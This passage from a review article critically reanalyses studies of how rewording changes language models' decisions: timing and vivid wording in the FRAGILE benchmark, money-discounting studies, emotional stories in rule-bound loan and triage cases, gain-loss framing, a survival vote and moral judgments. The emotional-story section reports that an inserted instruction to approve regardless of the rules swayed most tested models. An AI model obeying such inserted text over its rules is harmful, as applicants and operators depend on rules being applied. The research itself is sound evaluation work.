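Llama was probably close to guessing even without the timing words. Its choice changed on 42.2% of the paraphrased triage items, nearly always with a small shift in probability, and two random guesses would disagree 50% of the time. So the timing words probably overrode few sound clinical judgments. A model that can't identify the right answer may choose the one that mentions help "right now", since injured people usually do better with prompt treatment.

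This is still a reason not to let such a model sort patients, but its poor accuracy is a more basic one. The result is also weak evidence of how the same words would affect a model that otherwise categorizes patients reliably.

### Other models, and a third option

Hwang and colleagues also tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and three more open ones. They describe the open models as smaller variants, although Ministral-8B is about the same size as the main three. These are the flip rates with timing words:

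| Model | Triage | Supreme Court | Role conflicts | Moral dilemmas (GGB) | Moral dilemmas (UniBench) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 14.8% | 6.0% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.8% | 28.8% | 30.0% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.0% | 19.2% | 15.5% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 25.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 77.5% | 26.7% | 28.5% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 31.9% |
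| Qwen3-4B | 65.3% | 26.9% | 19.0% | 2.3% | 3.8% | 24.0% |

The paper gives no paraphrase rates by domain for these models, so most of the numbers are hard to interpret. Gemini's 30.0% flip rate on role conflicts might be almost all noise or almost all due to the timing words. GPT-4o-mini is easier to judge because its flip rates outside triage average only about 7%, so the timing words changed few decisions there even if they caused every flip. Triage probably accounts for about two-thirds of all its flips.

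Another test gave Llama-3.1-8B three options instead of two on 347 triage items. With timing words, its choice changed on 83.6% of them, compared with 78.8% in the two-option test. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a third option substantially amplifies the sensitivity. Some increase would occur by chance, though, because a model that guesses at random gives different answers to two versions of an item half the time with two options and two-thirds of the time with three.

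The paper presents the three options as patients and instructs the model to choose the most urgent. If one patient's description includes "right now" and another's includes "eventually", a model that picks the "right now" patient is following its instructions. The paper doesn't say which wording the third option gets. It reports that 75.2% of the items flipped towards "higher-ranked alternatives", but it labels these flips with an abbreviation it uses elsewhere for flips with a large shift in probability, so it isn't clear which the figure measures.

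### The 70-billion-parameter Llama

Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in the paper, has the highest flip rates. It has 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. It flips on 87.2% of decisions with timing words and on 86.1% across all three kinds of framing. If these figures were right, the larger model would be far more sensitive to framing than the small ones.

Noise alone can't produce a rate of 87%, because it makes two votes on identical text disagree at most half the time. To reach that rate, the rewording would have to reverse the model's choice almost every time, whatever the decision was about. Hwang and colleagues offer no explanation for the result.

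Two details suggest an error. The 70B model's flip rates for the three kinds of framing are nearly identical, between 84.7% and 87.2%, although the other models react very differently to each kind. The timing words also changed the 70B model's probabilities by an average L1 distance of 0.416, compared with 0.410 for Mistral-7B, which flipped on only 23.0% of decisions. It would be very odd for such similar average shifts to produce nearly four times as many flips in one model as in the other.

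The timing percentages in the table also add up to 136%, although every decision should fall into exactly one of four categories. The text gives the before and after figures for one category the other way round, at least for value-tinted narration, so they are probably swapped in the table. Correcting the swap would bring the total for that framing to 100%, but it wouldn't reduce the flip rate.

One possible cause is a mix-up of the option labels. If the scoring program swapped A and B in the framed version, a model that actually flipped on 13% of decisions would appear to flip on 87%. Nothing in the paper confirms this, but readers shouldn't use the figure as evidence about larger models until someone has checked the raw answers.

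### Choices between sooner and later money

Economists test attitudes to time more directly, by offering a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. These tests mostly measure patience, because the delay is stated openly. They show how much a delay matters to a model, and so how much FRAGILE's phrases might matter if the model took them literally.

Studies disagree even about whether models are more or less patient than people. *LLM economicus* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do, using sums of up to $1,000 and delays of one month to 50 years. It measured discounting with the hyperbolic formula, in which a sum x after a delay d is worth x/(1 + kd) now, and a larger k means less patience.

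Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found the opposite with a standard 27-question survey. People in the comparison group had a discount rate (k) of about 0.013 per day, while the models' rates were three to eight times lower. At those rates, a payment would lose half its value to a person after about 77 days, but to the models only after roughly 230 to 615 days. Reasoning in writing made a 4-billion-parameter version of the model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter version more patient.

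The two studies used different generations of models, and the survey's delays are at most about six months, so both results may be accurate for what the studies measured. But it would be unwise to call language models patient or impatient in general.

Even the more patient figures suggest something about FRAGILE. Suppose a model has a k of 0.003 per day and takes "over time" to mean a year. A benefit described that way would be worth less than half as much as the same benefit today, and the model should abandon its first choice unless that option was more than twice as good as the other. Outside triage, Llama and Mistral rarely flip more than they do after a paraphrase. They probably don't treat the phrases as delivery dates, or don't discount court rulings and family duties the way other models discount money. (The long-term wording also postpones the harms of the chosen option, which may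 cancel part of the effect.)

### The shape of the curve

A second disagreement is over how a model's valuation of a payment falls as the delay grows. Exponential discounting reduces the value by the same percentage for each extra day, while the hyperbolic formula reduces it by a larger percentage for early days than for later ones. Under the hyperbolic formula, a chooser can therefore reverse a preference between two payments when both are delayed by the same extra time.

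*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks models to choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The same sums can illustrate how hyperbolic and exponential discounting differ. A hyperbolic chooser with a k of 0.15 per day values the $110 at about $96 and takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, the chooser values them at about $18.20 and $19.50 and prefers to wait for the larger one. An exponential chooser would make the same choice in both cases.

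The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports magnitude, sign and hidden-zero effects in models and finds that they discount exponentially. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months, and found that a hyperbolic curve closely fits the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened, so the two studies' results might differ because they tested models of different sizes.

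But a researcher can fit a curve to almost any set of choices, including disorderly ones. A model that trades money against time should choose the later payment more often as the premium for waiting rises and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the premium and the delay, and most of its models, including several that reason before answering, didn't do this. Asking whether a model discounts exponentially or hyperbolically makes little sense if it doesn't show this pattern.

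*EconEvals* (2025) handles this sensibly. It calculates an implied interest rate only for models whose choices are consistent enough. Separate prompts specify which interest rate to use, so there is a correct answer and researchers can tell an unusual preference from an inability to do the calculation.

### Effects learned from the literature

The preprint argues that models aren't just repeating what they learned about human biases. By its reasoning, models that imitated the published findings should discount hyperbolically and show the decimal effect, in which people's patience changes when the amounts include odd cents. The tested models instead discounted exponentially and showed no decimal effect.

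This argument is only moderately convincing. The decimal effect is much more obscure than the magnitude effect, so a model could have learned the magnitude effect from its training data without learning the decimal effect. The hyperbolic curves in *Utility Engineering* also weaken the first half of the argument, at least for larger models.

Models have clearly learned about hyperbolic discounting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes an explanation in which a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but chose to wait once the earlier sum fell to 16 cents. The model called this a common pattern and named hyperbolic discounting. Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, also find familiar human biases in several models, but they use standard vignettes, which models are especially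 likely to have seen in training.

The preprint's explanation is that large sums lie closer to words about delay and the future in the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Mentioning a large sum might then make a model more likely to choose the later option. This is plausible, but finding that the representations are close doesn't show that their closeness causes the choice.

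### Equal delays in different words

In the preprint, spelling out the options' $0 payments led to more patient choices, which is known as the hidden-zero effect. This is the best evidence from these money studies that wording alone can change whether a model chooses a sooner or a later payment.

An even simpler test would offer the same payment "in 365 days" and "in a year". Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, come close to it. They asked Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba, to advise a user choosing between one sum now and another later. They used 12 delays, from an hour to ten years, and stated most of them in days because "in a year" has extra associations with the calendar. They also multiplied both sums by the same factor, from 0.3 to 8, which changed the amounts but not their ratio.

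The model recommended the later sum in 54.7% of its answers. Averaged across the delays, the later sum had to be about 2.7 times the earlier one before the model was indifferent. Mráz and Shenk didn't test the "in a year" wording, so their concern about the calendar is still a reasonable guess. Testing that wording would take only a few hundred more prompts, and any consistent difference would be hard to attribute to the facts.

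### Delays that should decide the matter

Rios-Sialer and colleagues provide a positive control for timing. Their 960 investment prompts offer a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts add a deadline of between one and five years. In these prompts, only the six-month option can pay out in time, so the size of the later sum is irrelevant.

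Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the most closely studied model, chose the ten-year option about half the time anyway. Its answer depended mainly on which option came first, and changing the size of the later reward made almost no difference, so the even split wasn't evidence that it rated the options equally. Without a deadline, the model's preference stayed the same when the order changed, so swapping the labels in that condition would have made it look reliable.

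Of the 30 models in the study, only those from the leading commercial families, such as Anthropic's Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the option that met the deadline at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so by using a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

In FRAGILE, timing words changed Qwen3-4B's answer on 65.3% of triage items. Qwen3-4B is the same size and from the same family as the model that ignored the deadlines, so a model can evidently react strongly to words about time without working out what a delay implies. Almost all of FRAGILE's timing results come from small models, which makes them a poor guide to models that can do this reasoning. Those models might ignore a phrase like "in the long run" when the facts are fixed, but they might also change their answers more often in triage, because they would work out what a delay means for a bleeding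 patient.

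## What happens when the wording is more vivid or emotional

Researchers have tested at least three kinds of vivid or emotional wording, and a result about one may not apply to the others. A vivid option describes the same action in livelier words, such as "Hammer the flats back into shape" in the flood decision. An emotional story adds material to the case, such as a letter from a mother whose children are sleeping on the floor of a gym. An emotional user tells the model how they feel without changing the case: "I'm terrified of getting this wrong. Which building should we repair?"

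Only the vivid option is strictly a rewording. The mother's letter adds facts that may or may not be relevant to the decision, and the user's fear is a fact about the user.

### A vivid option

In FRAGILE's vividness test, vivid wording changed models' choices no more often than an ordinary paraphrase did. Llama-3.1-8B changed its choice in 17.4% of decisions when the option it had rejected was reworded vividly, and in 18.5% after a paraphrase. The corresponding rates were 8.6% and 11.3% for Mistral-7B, and both were 14.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Hwang and colleagues also conclude that vividness has no systematic effect on these changes beyond that of a paraphrase.

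Each cell below gives the flip rate with vivid wording, then the rate with paraphrases.

| Domain | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | 32.2% / 32.8% | 10.8% / 7.0% | 17.0% / 17.8% |
| Supreme Court cases | 8.5% / 15.2% | 8.3% / 8.8% | 9.6% / 7.8% |
| Role conflicts | 19.2% / 19.0% | 4.5% / 23.2% | 17.2% / 26.0% |
| Moral dilemmas | 12.9% / 12.7% | 9.6% / 8.8% | 12.5% / 9.2% |

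As in the timing test, the odd results are in role conflicts, where Mistral flipped five times as often after a paraphrase as after vivid wording. The back-translated texts may again be the cause. Averaged across the other domains, vivid wording still adds very little: Mistral flipped 9.6% of the time after vivid wording and 8.2% after a paraphrase, and Qwen flipped 13.0% and 11.6% of the time.

The known faults in the vivid texts, such as extra length and added benefits, make this result more convincing, because they would probably produce extra flips and there were none overall.

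Other features of the test could hide an effect. As with timing, the rewrite applies to an option's harms as well as its benefits, and a model that dislikes the framed wording would look stable. If the paraphrases reworded both options but the vivid version reworded only one, the baseline is also too high.

Vivid wording had a small effect on the models' probabilities. Flips with a large shift in probability were somewhat more common with vivid wording than with paraphrases: 9.2% against 1.0% for Llama, 8.2% against 6.1% for Mistral, and 13.2% against 10.1% for Qwen. The total number of flips didn't rise, because flips with a small shift became rarer.

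Llama's gap is probably exaggerated. The paper gives Llama's rate of large-shift flips as 9.2% in one table and 3.8% in others, possibly again because some of the L1 scores were halved. If 3.8% is the right figure to compare with the paraphrases, Llama's gap is 2.8 points, close to Mistral's 2.1 and Qwen's 3.1. Vivid wording would then firmly reverse two or three more decisions in a hundred than paraphrasing does.

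Vividness also looks weaker than timing partly because the timing test included triage items. Hwang and colleagues compared the average L1 distances on only the datasets that have all three kinds of framing, which excludes those items. On these datasets, vivid wording moved Llama's probabilities slightly further than timing words did, by 0.059, and Qwen's about equally far. It moved only Mistral's less, by 0.044.

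With vivid wording, the other models' average flip rates were 7.3% (GPT-4o-mini), 11.5% (Qwen3-4B), 15.5% (Llama-3.2-3B), 15.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and 21.5% (Ministral-8B). GPT-4o-mini changed its choice in only 0.8% of Supreme Court cases. In triage, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate with vivid wording was 28.5% when it had three options, a little lower than the 32.2% when it had two. This doesn't fit the paper's general claim that a third option amplifies sensitivity to framing.

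### An emotional story in a case with a rule

People who apply for loans or appeal against grades often describe their hardships, which officials may have to ignore. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether language models can ignore such details. They wrote nine cases, three each about grade appeals, loan applications and emergency patients. Each case includes written rules and enough facts to determine the answer.

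In the mortgage case, the applicant needs a credit score of at least 680, debt payments of no more than 40% of income, and documents that confirm the income. The applicant has a score of 672 and meets the other conditions, so the model should refuse. Chun and Elkins gave the models three kinds of prompt:

- The emotional version adds a story about insecure housing and personal danger.
- The neutral version adds a passage of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a botanical garden.
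- The evidence version raises the score to 700, so the model should approve. This is the positive control.

The stories came in three levels of intensity and in both polished and fragmentary prose ("Please help. Very bad time."). Eight models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3 and four other open models) answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, giving 16,564 usable answers.

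The emotional stories made almost no difference. Approvals (for patients, being treated first) were 0.1 points lower with them than with the neutral text, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points lower to 1.4 points higher. In the mortgage case, approvals were 0.4 points higher with the emotional stories. The most intense stories had no more effect than the mildest. Chun and Elkins also paired answers to the emotional and neutral versions of the same case. The answers differed in 194 of 6,734 pairs, and in slightly over half of those, the emotional version got the less favourable answer.

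Mistral-7B was the only model with a statistically significant change, and its approval rate was 2.6 points lower after an emotional story. But Mistral gave more unusable answers to the neutral prompts than to the emotional ones, which could account for the whole difference.

The positive control worked well in most cases. When the evidence changed, the models gave the new correct answer 82.2% of the time overall, and 97% to 100% of the time in four of the financial and medical cases. But the rates were only 44.1% and 55.3% in two of the grade appeals. Because the models missed a decisive change in the evidence about half the time in those appeals, the finding that a story doesn't change their answers is less secure for grades than for loans and triage.

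The models did detect the stories. The answer form had a place to list ignored facts, and 53.9% of answers to emotional prompts mentioned something emotional there, compared with 4.8% of answers to neutral prompts. In a separate test of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning, the model mentioned the story in every emotional case and explicitly rejected it before applying the rules.

The neutral texts are less neutral than they should be. One of the paper's samples includes a request to judge the case "strictly according to the admissible information and applicable rules". That sample has 64 words and the matching emotional text has 90, although Chun and Elkins say they matched lengths to within 10%. If the neutral text made models stricter, though, the emotional version should have had more approvals than the neutral one, and it didn't.

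### Taking the instructions away

A model might ignore a story only because it was instructed to. In the main experiment, the prompt labelled the story inadmissible, and the rules for each role also excluded personal stories. Chun and Elkins removed these safeguards in two further experiments. One changed the labels and instructions, and the other changed the rules and the story's position. The table shows how much the emotional story changed approvals.

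| Version of the prompt | Change in approvals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Story labelled inadmissible, with an instruction to ignore it | −0.4 points | −4.1 to 3.4 |
| Story labelled "additional context", with an instruction to use the facts and rules | −1.1 | −4.7 to 2.5 |
| Story labelled "applicant statement", with no instruction about it | 1.0 | −2.5 to 4.6 |
| Story placed among the facts of the case | 1.1 | −2.5 to 4.8 |
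| Rule against personal stories removed | −0.3 | −3.8 to 3.1 |
| Story among the facts, and rule against stories removed | 2.4 | −1.1 to 5.8 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. Chun and Elkins had decided to treat anything within three points of zero as negligible, and they say that even the last result falls within this range. Its estimate of 2.4 points does, but the interval reaches 5.8. Placing the story among the facts raised its effect by an average of 2.3 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points. The experiment found no sign that a model needs these safeguards, but it was too small to show that they make no difference.

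Other variations also had little effect. Approvals fell by 0.8 points when models answered in ordinary prose instead of filling in a form. To check that the models hadn't memorised common cutoffs such as 680, Chun and Elkins tried unusual ones, including a credit score of 723. Three models made the same decisions with and without the emotional story in all four of these cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote more persuasive stories, some of which hinted at relevant evidence or appealed to authority. These raised approvals by 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 4.8.

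Stories of hardship didn't get the models to set aside the rules, but a direct instruction worked on most of them. When Chun and Elkins inserted an instruction to approve regardless of the rules, approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that didn't follow it.

### When the story might be evidence

Chun and Elkins wrote their stories to be irrelevant under the rules, but a real story may contain evidence that a model would be wrong to ignore. A patient who describes terrible pain may be more seriously ill, and a borrower's account of losing a job bears on whether they will repay the loan.

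This problem is harder to avoid in immigration law, where hardship can qualify a person for an exception. In response to reviewers, Chun and Elkins added five immigration cases, including an asylum deadline and the number of days a person must have spent in the country to become a citizen. They left out rules where a story could plausibly support a claim to an exception.

Across 14,183 answers, emotional stories raised approvals by a small but statistically significant 0.8 points (interval 0.4 to 1.1). The asylum case had the most extreme stories in the study, about torture and persecution, but approvals there didn't change at all. The largest effect was 2.1 points, in the case about the residence requirement for citizenship.

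Most of the 0.8-point average effect seems to come from Llama-3-8B, whose approval rate rose by 6.1 points after an emotional story. If all eight models count equally, it contributes about 0.76 points, and the average for the other seven is close to zero. Llama-3-8B's increase is twice what Chun and Elkins call negligible, so the small overall average is reassuring about most of these models but not about Llama-3-8B.

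### The comparison with people

Chun and Elkins describe the effect on models as about 100 times smaller than the effect on people. They measure both with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

More vivid or emotional wording had an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.003 on the models' choices, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people. About 35% of the models' answers were approvals. From that baseline, an h of 0.3 would raise approvals to about 50%, and an h of 0.8 would raise them to about 74%.

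The human figures come from different tasks. A review of 136 studies of how people choose between risks found an average effect of about 0.31. Another review, of 48 studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence, found effects of 0.30 to 0.45. The jurors' task is the closer match, but jurors have to weigh contested testimony, while the mortgage case only requires comparing 672 with 680. A loan officer given that rule might also refuse almost every time. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that no people judged their nine cases and call a study with human participants the most important next step.

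The paper lists several other limits. The cases are invented, nearly all have a clear answer, and all are in English. Each conversation has only one turn, so the study can't show whether repeated appeals would eventually change a model's choice. No one outside the project rated how moving the stories were.

### An emotional user

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested how a user's feelings affect a model's accuracy. They had a model write sentences expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, told it not to change any facts, and put one of these sentences before each ordinary test question. Three models (Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2) answered questions from six benchmarks on arithmetic, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and mixed hard reasoning problems.

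Accuracy usually changed very little. It was most stable on arithmetic and medical questions and varied more on questions about social situations, where a person's feelings are more likely to seem relevant. Changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" had only a modest further effect on accuracy for the medical questions. Sentences written by four graduate students led to the same general conclusion as machine-written ones.

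But accuracy can stay almost the same while many answers change. Suppose that, on a test of 1,000 questions, fearful wording turns 40 of a model's correct answers wrong and 38 of its wrong answers correct. Accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, but a flip rate would show that at least 78 answers had changed.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose which emotion to express for each question, and this improved accuracy more reliably than using any one emotion throughout. This suggests that the emotional sentences do change some answers, since choosing between them couldn't have helped otherwise. Some of these changes may be due to the extra words more than the emotion.

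The study uses questions with correct answers, so it provides little evidence about decisions that depend on values. A frightened user may not affect a model's arithmetic but could still make it more cautious when choosing which building to repair.

### Whether a rule explains the difference

Some studies report that emotional wording changes models' decisions. Zhao and colleagues cite one in which emotional descriptions led models to punish people more severely for breaking a social norm, and others in which giving a model an emotional role changed how it cooperated or bargained. Tasks like these usually have no written rule that determines the answer. This might suggest that models respond to emotion only when they have no rule to follow and must use their own judgment.

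FRAGILE's vividness results complicate this explanation. Its moral dilemmas and role conflicts have no cutoff like the one for credit scores, and models' choices often change when the scenarios are paraphrased. Yet vivid wording caused few extra flips, so the lack of a rule evidently doesn't make every kind of wording matter. The content probably matters too, since a story about suffering gives a reason to help, which a livelier verb doesn't.

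The experiments that removed instructions don't test the explanation either. Chun and Elkins removed the statement that stories don't count but kept the rule that the score must be at least 680, so the model could still get the right answer by comparing two numbers.

A rule might also reduce the effect of an emotional story simply by making the decision one-sided. The paired answers in Chun and Elkins' main experiment disagreed only 2.9% of the time, as we would expect if the models gave their preferred answer about 98.5% of the time (2 × 0.985 × 0.015 ≈ 0.03). If an emotional story multiplied the odds of approval by 1.5, approvals would rise from 50% to 60% in an evenly balanced case (a Cohen's h of about 0.2), but only from 1.5% to about 2.2% in a case the model rarely approves.

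Across all nine cases, the same influence would raise approvals by about 0.6 points and give an h of about 0.01. This h is well within the interval Chun and Elkins report, so their main experiment couldn't have detected the influence. A tiny h in one-sided cases is compatible with a noticeable effect in close ones, though their data don't show that stories have this much influence.

Chun and Elkins also tested three borderline cases, where an emotional story raised approvals by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1). The largest rise was 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to 17.9), in a grade appeal where the model had to decide whether a student who had finished 40% of the work had made "substantial progress". This rise could be chance, and they treat it as a reason for a larger study, but one would expect a story to matter in a case like this.

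To separate the effect of a rule from the effect of a one-sided case, a researcher could vary both:

| | Clear case | Close case |
|---|---|---|
| With a rule | The score is 600 and the cutoff is 680. | The score is 700 and the cutoff is 680, but the income documents are hard to read. |
| Without a rule | The score is 450, and the model must use its judgment. | The score is 672, and the model must use its judgment. |

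The researcher would first adjust the two close cases, one with a rule and one without, until the model approved each about half the time with a neutral text, then add the same emotional story to both. If the story changed the approval rate less in the case with a rule, the rule itself would be reducing the story's influence. If it changed both rates equally, the rule would help only when it determines the answer, and a lender couldn't rely on it to keep hardship stories from influencing the close applications.

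## How these shifts compare with those from other rewordings

Retelling the scenario to emphasise a value changes more choices than either of the other two kinds of rewording in FRAGILE. Each cell below gives Hwang and colleagues' flip rate for the retold scenario, then their rate for a paraphrase.

| Domain | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | 58.0% / 26.4% | 48.0% / 28.3% | 45.0% / 34.0% |
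| Supreme Court cases | 39.9% / 18.5% | 41.5% / 25.0% | 49.2% / 19.5% |
| Role conflicts | 40.2% / 16.5% | 35.2% / 29.0% | 55.2% / 28.0% |
| Moral dilemmas | 38.0% / 14.3% | 33.4% / 12.4% | 42.6% / 13.1% |
| Reported average | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |

The retelling adds 15 to 26 points to the average flip rate. Unlike the timing words, it causes more flips than a paraphrase in every domain and every model, and the gaps are about as large when triage is excluded. Outside triage, GPT-4o-mini's choices rarely changed with timing words, but they flipped on 24% to 36% of the retold decisions. The paper gives no paraphrase rates for this model.

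This is roughly what one would expect if content matters more than style. But the retellings have the benchmark's lowest scores for preserving the facts, so some of the flips are probably reasonable responses to new information.

Combining frames didn't increase the effect. Llama changed its choice on 39.9% of decisions with a value-tinted story alone, 28.1% when the story also had vivid wording, and 30.6% when it had timing words instead. The combined test may have used a different mix of decisions.

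### Gains restated as losses

The disease problem is a stricter test because its two versions describe the same numbers. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four problems of this kind in November 2026, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each problem puts 600 units at risk, such as 600 people or $600,000. The safe option keeps a third of them for certain, and the gamble keeps either all or none. Every problem appeared in both gain and loss wording, and the models made 11,519 choices in total.

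Before choosing, a model could read either none of seven information cards or up to two, three or four of them. The cards covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how much less often, in percentage points, each model chose the safe option under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Two cards | Three cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
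| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With no cards, every model's choices shifted in the direction that Tversky and Kahneman found in people. With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them. But only two were negligible by the study's standard, which required the whole 95% interval to lie within 10 points of zero.

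The cards may have narrowed the gap between gain and loss wording by making the safe option more attractive, rather than by protecting models against framing. Most cards gave reasons against the gamble, such as later results or extra side effects. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording. Making that option more attractive could therefore raise only the loss-wording rate, which would narrow the gap even if the model remained just as sensitive to wording. The prompts also differed, because models without cards answered at once, while the others first had to pick their cards.

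GPT-4o-mini's choices are harder to explain. Under loss wording, it chose the safe option 60% of the time with two cards but only 34% with four, even though the cards favored the safe option.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all the remaining gap came from the outbreak described in deaths. Without the outbreak, their gaps with cards are at most three points. The models may have recognised the famous problem or reacted to the mention of deaths. The two versions are also not quite equivalent, because "200 people are saved for certain" doesn't strictly specify what happens to the other 400.

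The no-card gap also varied across the original wording and two paraphrases, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model.

### A vote on who survives

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a vote between options A and B in which voters can die. In the first prompt, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than half choose B. In the second, anyone who chooses B dies if more than half choose A, and everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first prompt and 68.8% of answers to the second.

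These percentages count refusals and unusable replies as not choosing B. Among the replies that made a choice, B's share rose from 4.5% to 76.5%. The Claude models never chose B under the first prompt and always chose it under the second, apart from the 27% of replies that made no choice.

Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent and give a table of outcomes to prove it. But the table fills in outcomes that the prompts leave out:

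| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Every living human | Unstated |
| A's supporters if A wins | Survive | Unstated |
| B's supporters if B wins | Unstated | Survive |
| B's supporters in an exact tie | Exempt from the death rule | Unstated |

Neither prompt strictly follows from the other, although most readers would fill in the missing details the same way and an exact tie is unlikely in a large vote. The first prompt guarantees survival only to people who choose A, and the second guarantees it only if B wins, so each leaves out the main attraction of one option.

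A deeper problem is that choosing A under the first wording and B under the second could be consistent even if the prompts were logically equivalent, because the wording changes what a sensible voter should expect others to do. On the natural reading, choosing A is always safe, so the reason to choose B is to protect the other people who choose it. Whether that is worth the risk depends on how many others are likely to choose B, and they have presumably read the same prompt. A voter who expected others to answer as these models did would predict that B loses under the first wording and wins under the second.

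An exploratory comparison suggests that reasoning reduces the effect. Under the second prompt, models chose B in 81.1% of answers without visible reasoning and 25.4% of answers with it. Reasoning may have led them to notice that A is always safe, but the two groups also contained different models. The study tested 82 models but used only one pair of prompts, so it can't show how typical this difference is.

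### Moral stories and the word "not"

The next two studies concern moral judgment, and the first changes who tells the story. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Another model edited the posts, and four models then judged who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, both or neither. (They could also give no verdict.)

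Trivial edits to a post, such as altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This was no more than expected by chance, since the models disagreed with their own earlier verdicts on 4% to 13% of unedited posts. Retelling the post from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. The third-person versions had more effect than the first-person ones, which kept the original narrator but dropped the forum's language.

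A change of narrator can be informative, because people tend to describe their own quarrels favourably. The comparison may also be flawed, because the paper describes the instructions as tailored to each format in one passage and as identical in another. If they differed, they could account for part of the effect. In a separate test on 100 unedited posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message (the background instructions a developer sets) changed 22.5% of verdicts.

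Adding a sentence could also have the opposite of its intended effect. In one post, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking for a verdict, three of the four models changed their verdict from nobody being at fault to him being at fault.

*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested changes in sentence structure. The study gave 23 models 14 ethical dilemmas and asked each model whether it agreed with a proposed decision. The decision was worded in four ways: that someone should do something, that they should not do it, that a goal is worth pursuing even if it requires the act, and that the goal is not worth pursuing if it requires the act. With 30 samples for each version, the study has 39,975 usable decisions.

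For each model and dilemma, Elkins and Chun calculated how often the model endorsed the act under each wording, then subtracted the lowest rate from the highest. The difference averaged 52 percentage points overall, 81 for small open models, and 36 for both American and Chinese commercial models.

The scoring counts disagreement with "they should not do it" as support for doing it. Someone who thinks that withdrawing retirement savings early is optional can consistently reject both "she should withdraw them" and "she should not withdraw them", yet would get the worst possible score.

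A model that disagrees with everything would get the same score, and the small open models come close. They disagreed with 71% of the "should" statements and 80% of the "should not" statements. Elkins and Chun suggest that these models fail to process the word "not". That would also explain the figures, since a model that ignored the word would answer both statements the same way. The scores can't distinguish this failure from a habit of disagreeing or a belief that the act is optional.

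Taking the largest gap among four versions also inflates the result. A model with a 50% chance of agreeing, whatever the wording, would still have an average gap of about 0.19 with 30 samples per version. That is just under 0.2, the threshold below which Elkins and Chun call a model robust.

### Why these results don't form a ranking

Here are the main results together:

| Study | What changed | What the number measures | Result |
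|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | The value a story emphasises | Share of majority choices that changed | 36% to 47% |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | Gains became losses | Difference in how often models chose the safe option | 27 to 79 points |
| Wang and Zhang | The description of a voting rule | Difference in how often models chose B | 64.5 points |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | The point of view | Share of verdicts that changed, with five possible | 24.3% |
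| Elkins and Chun | The sentence structure | Largest gap among four versions | 52 points |

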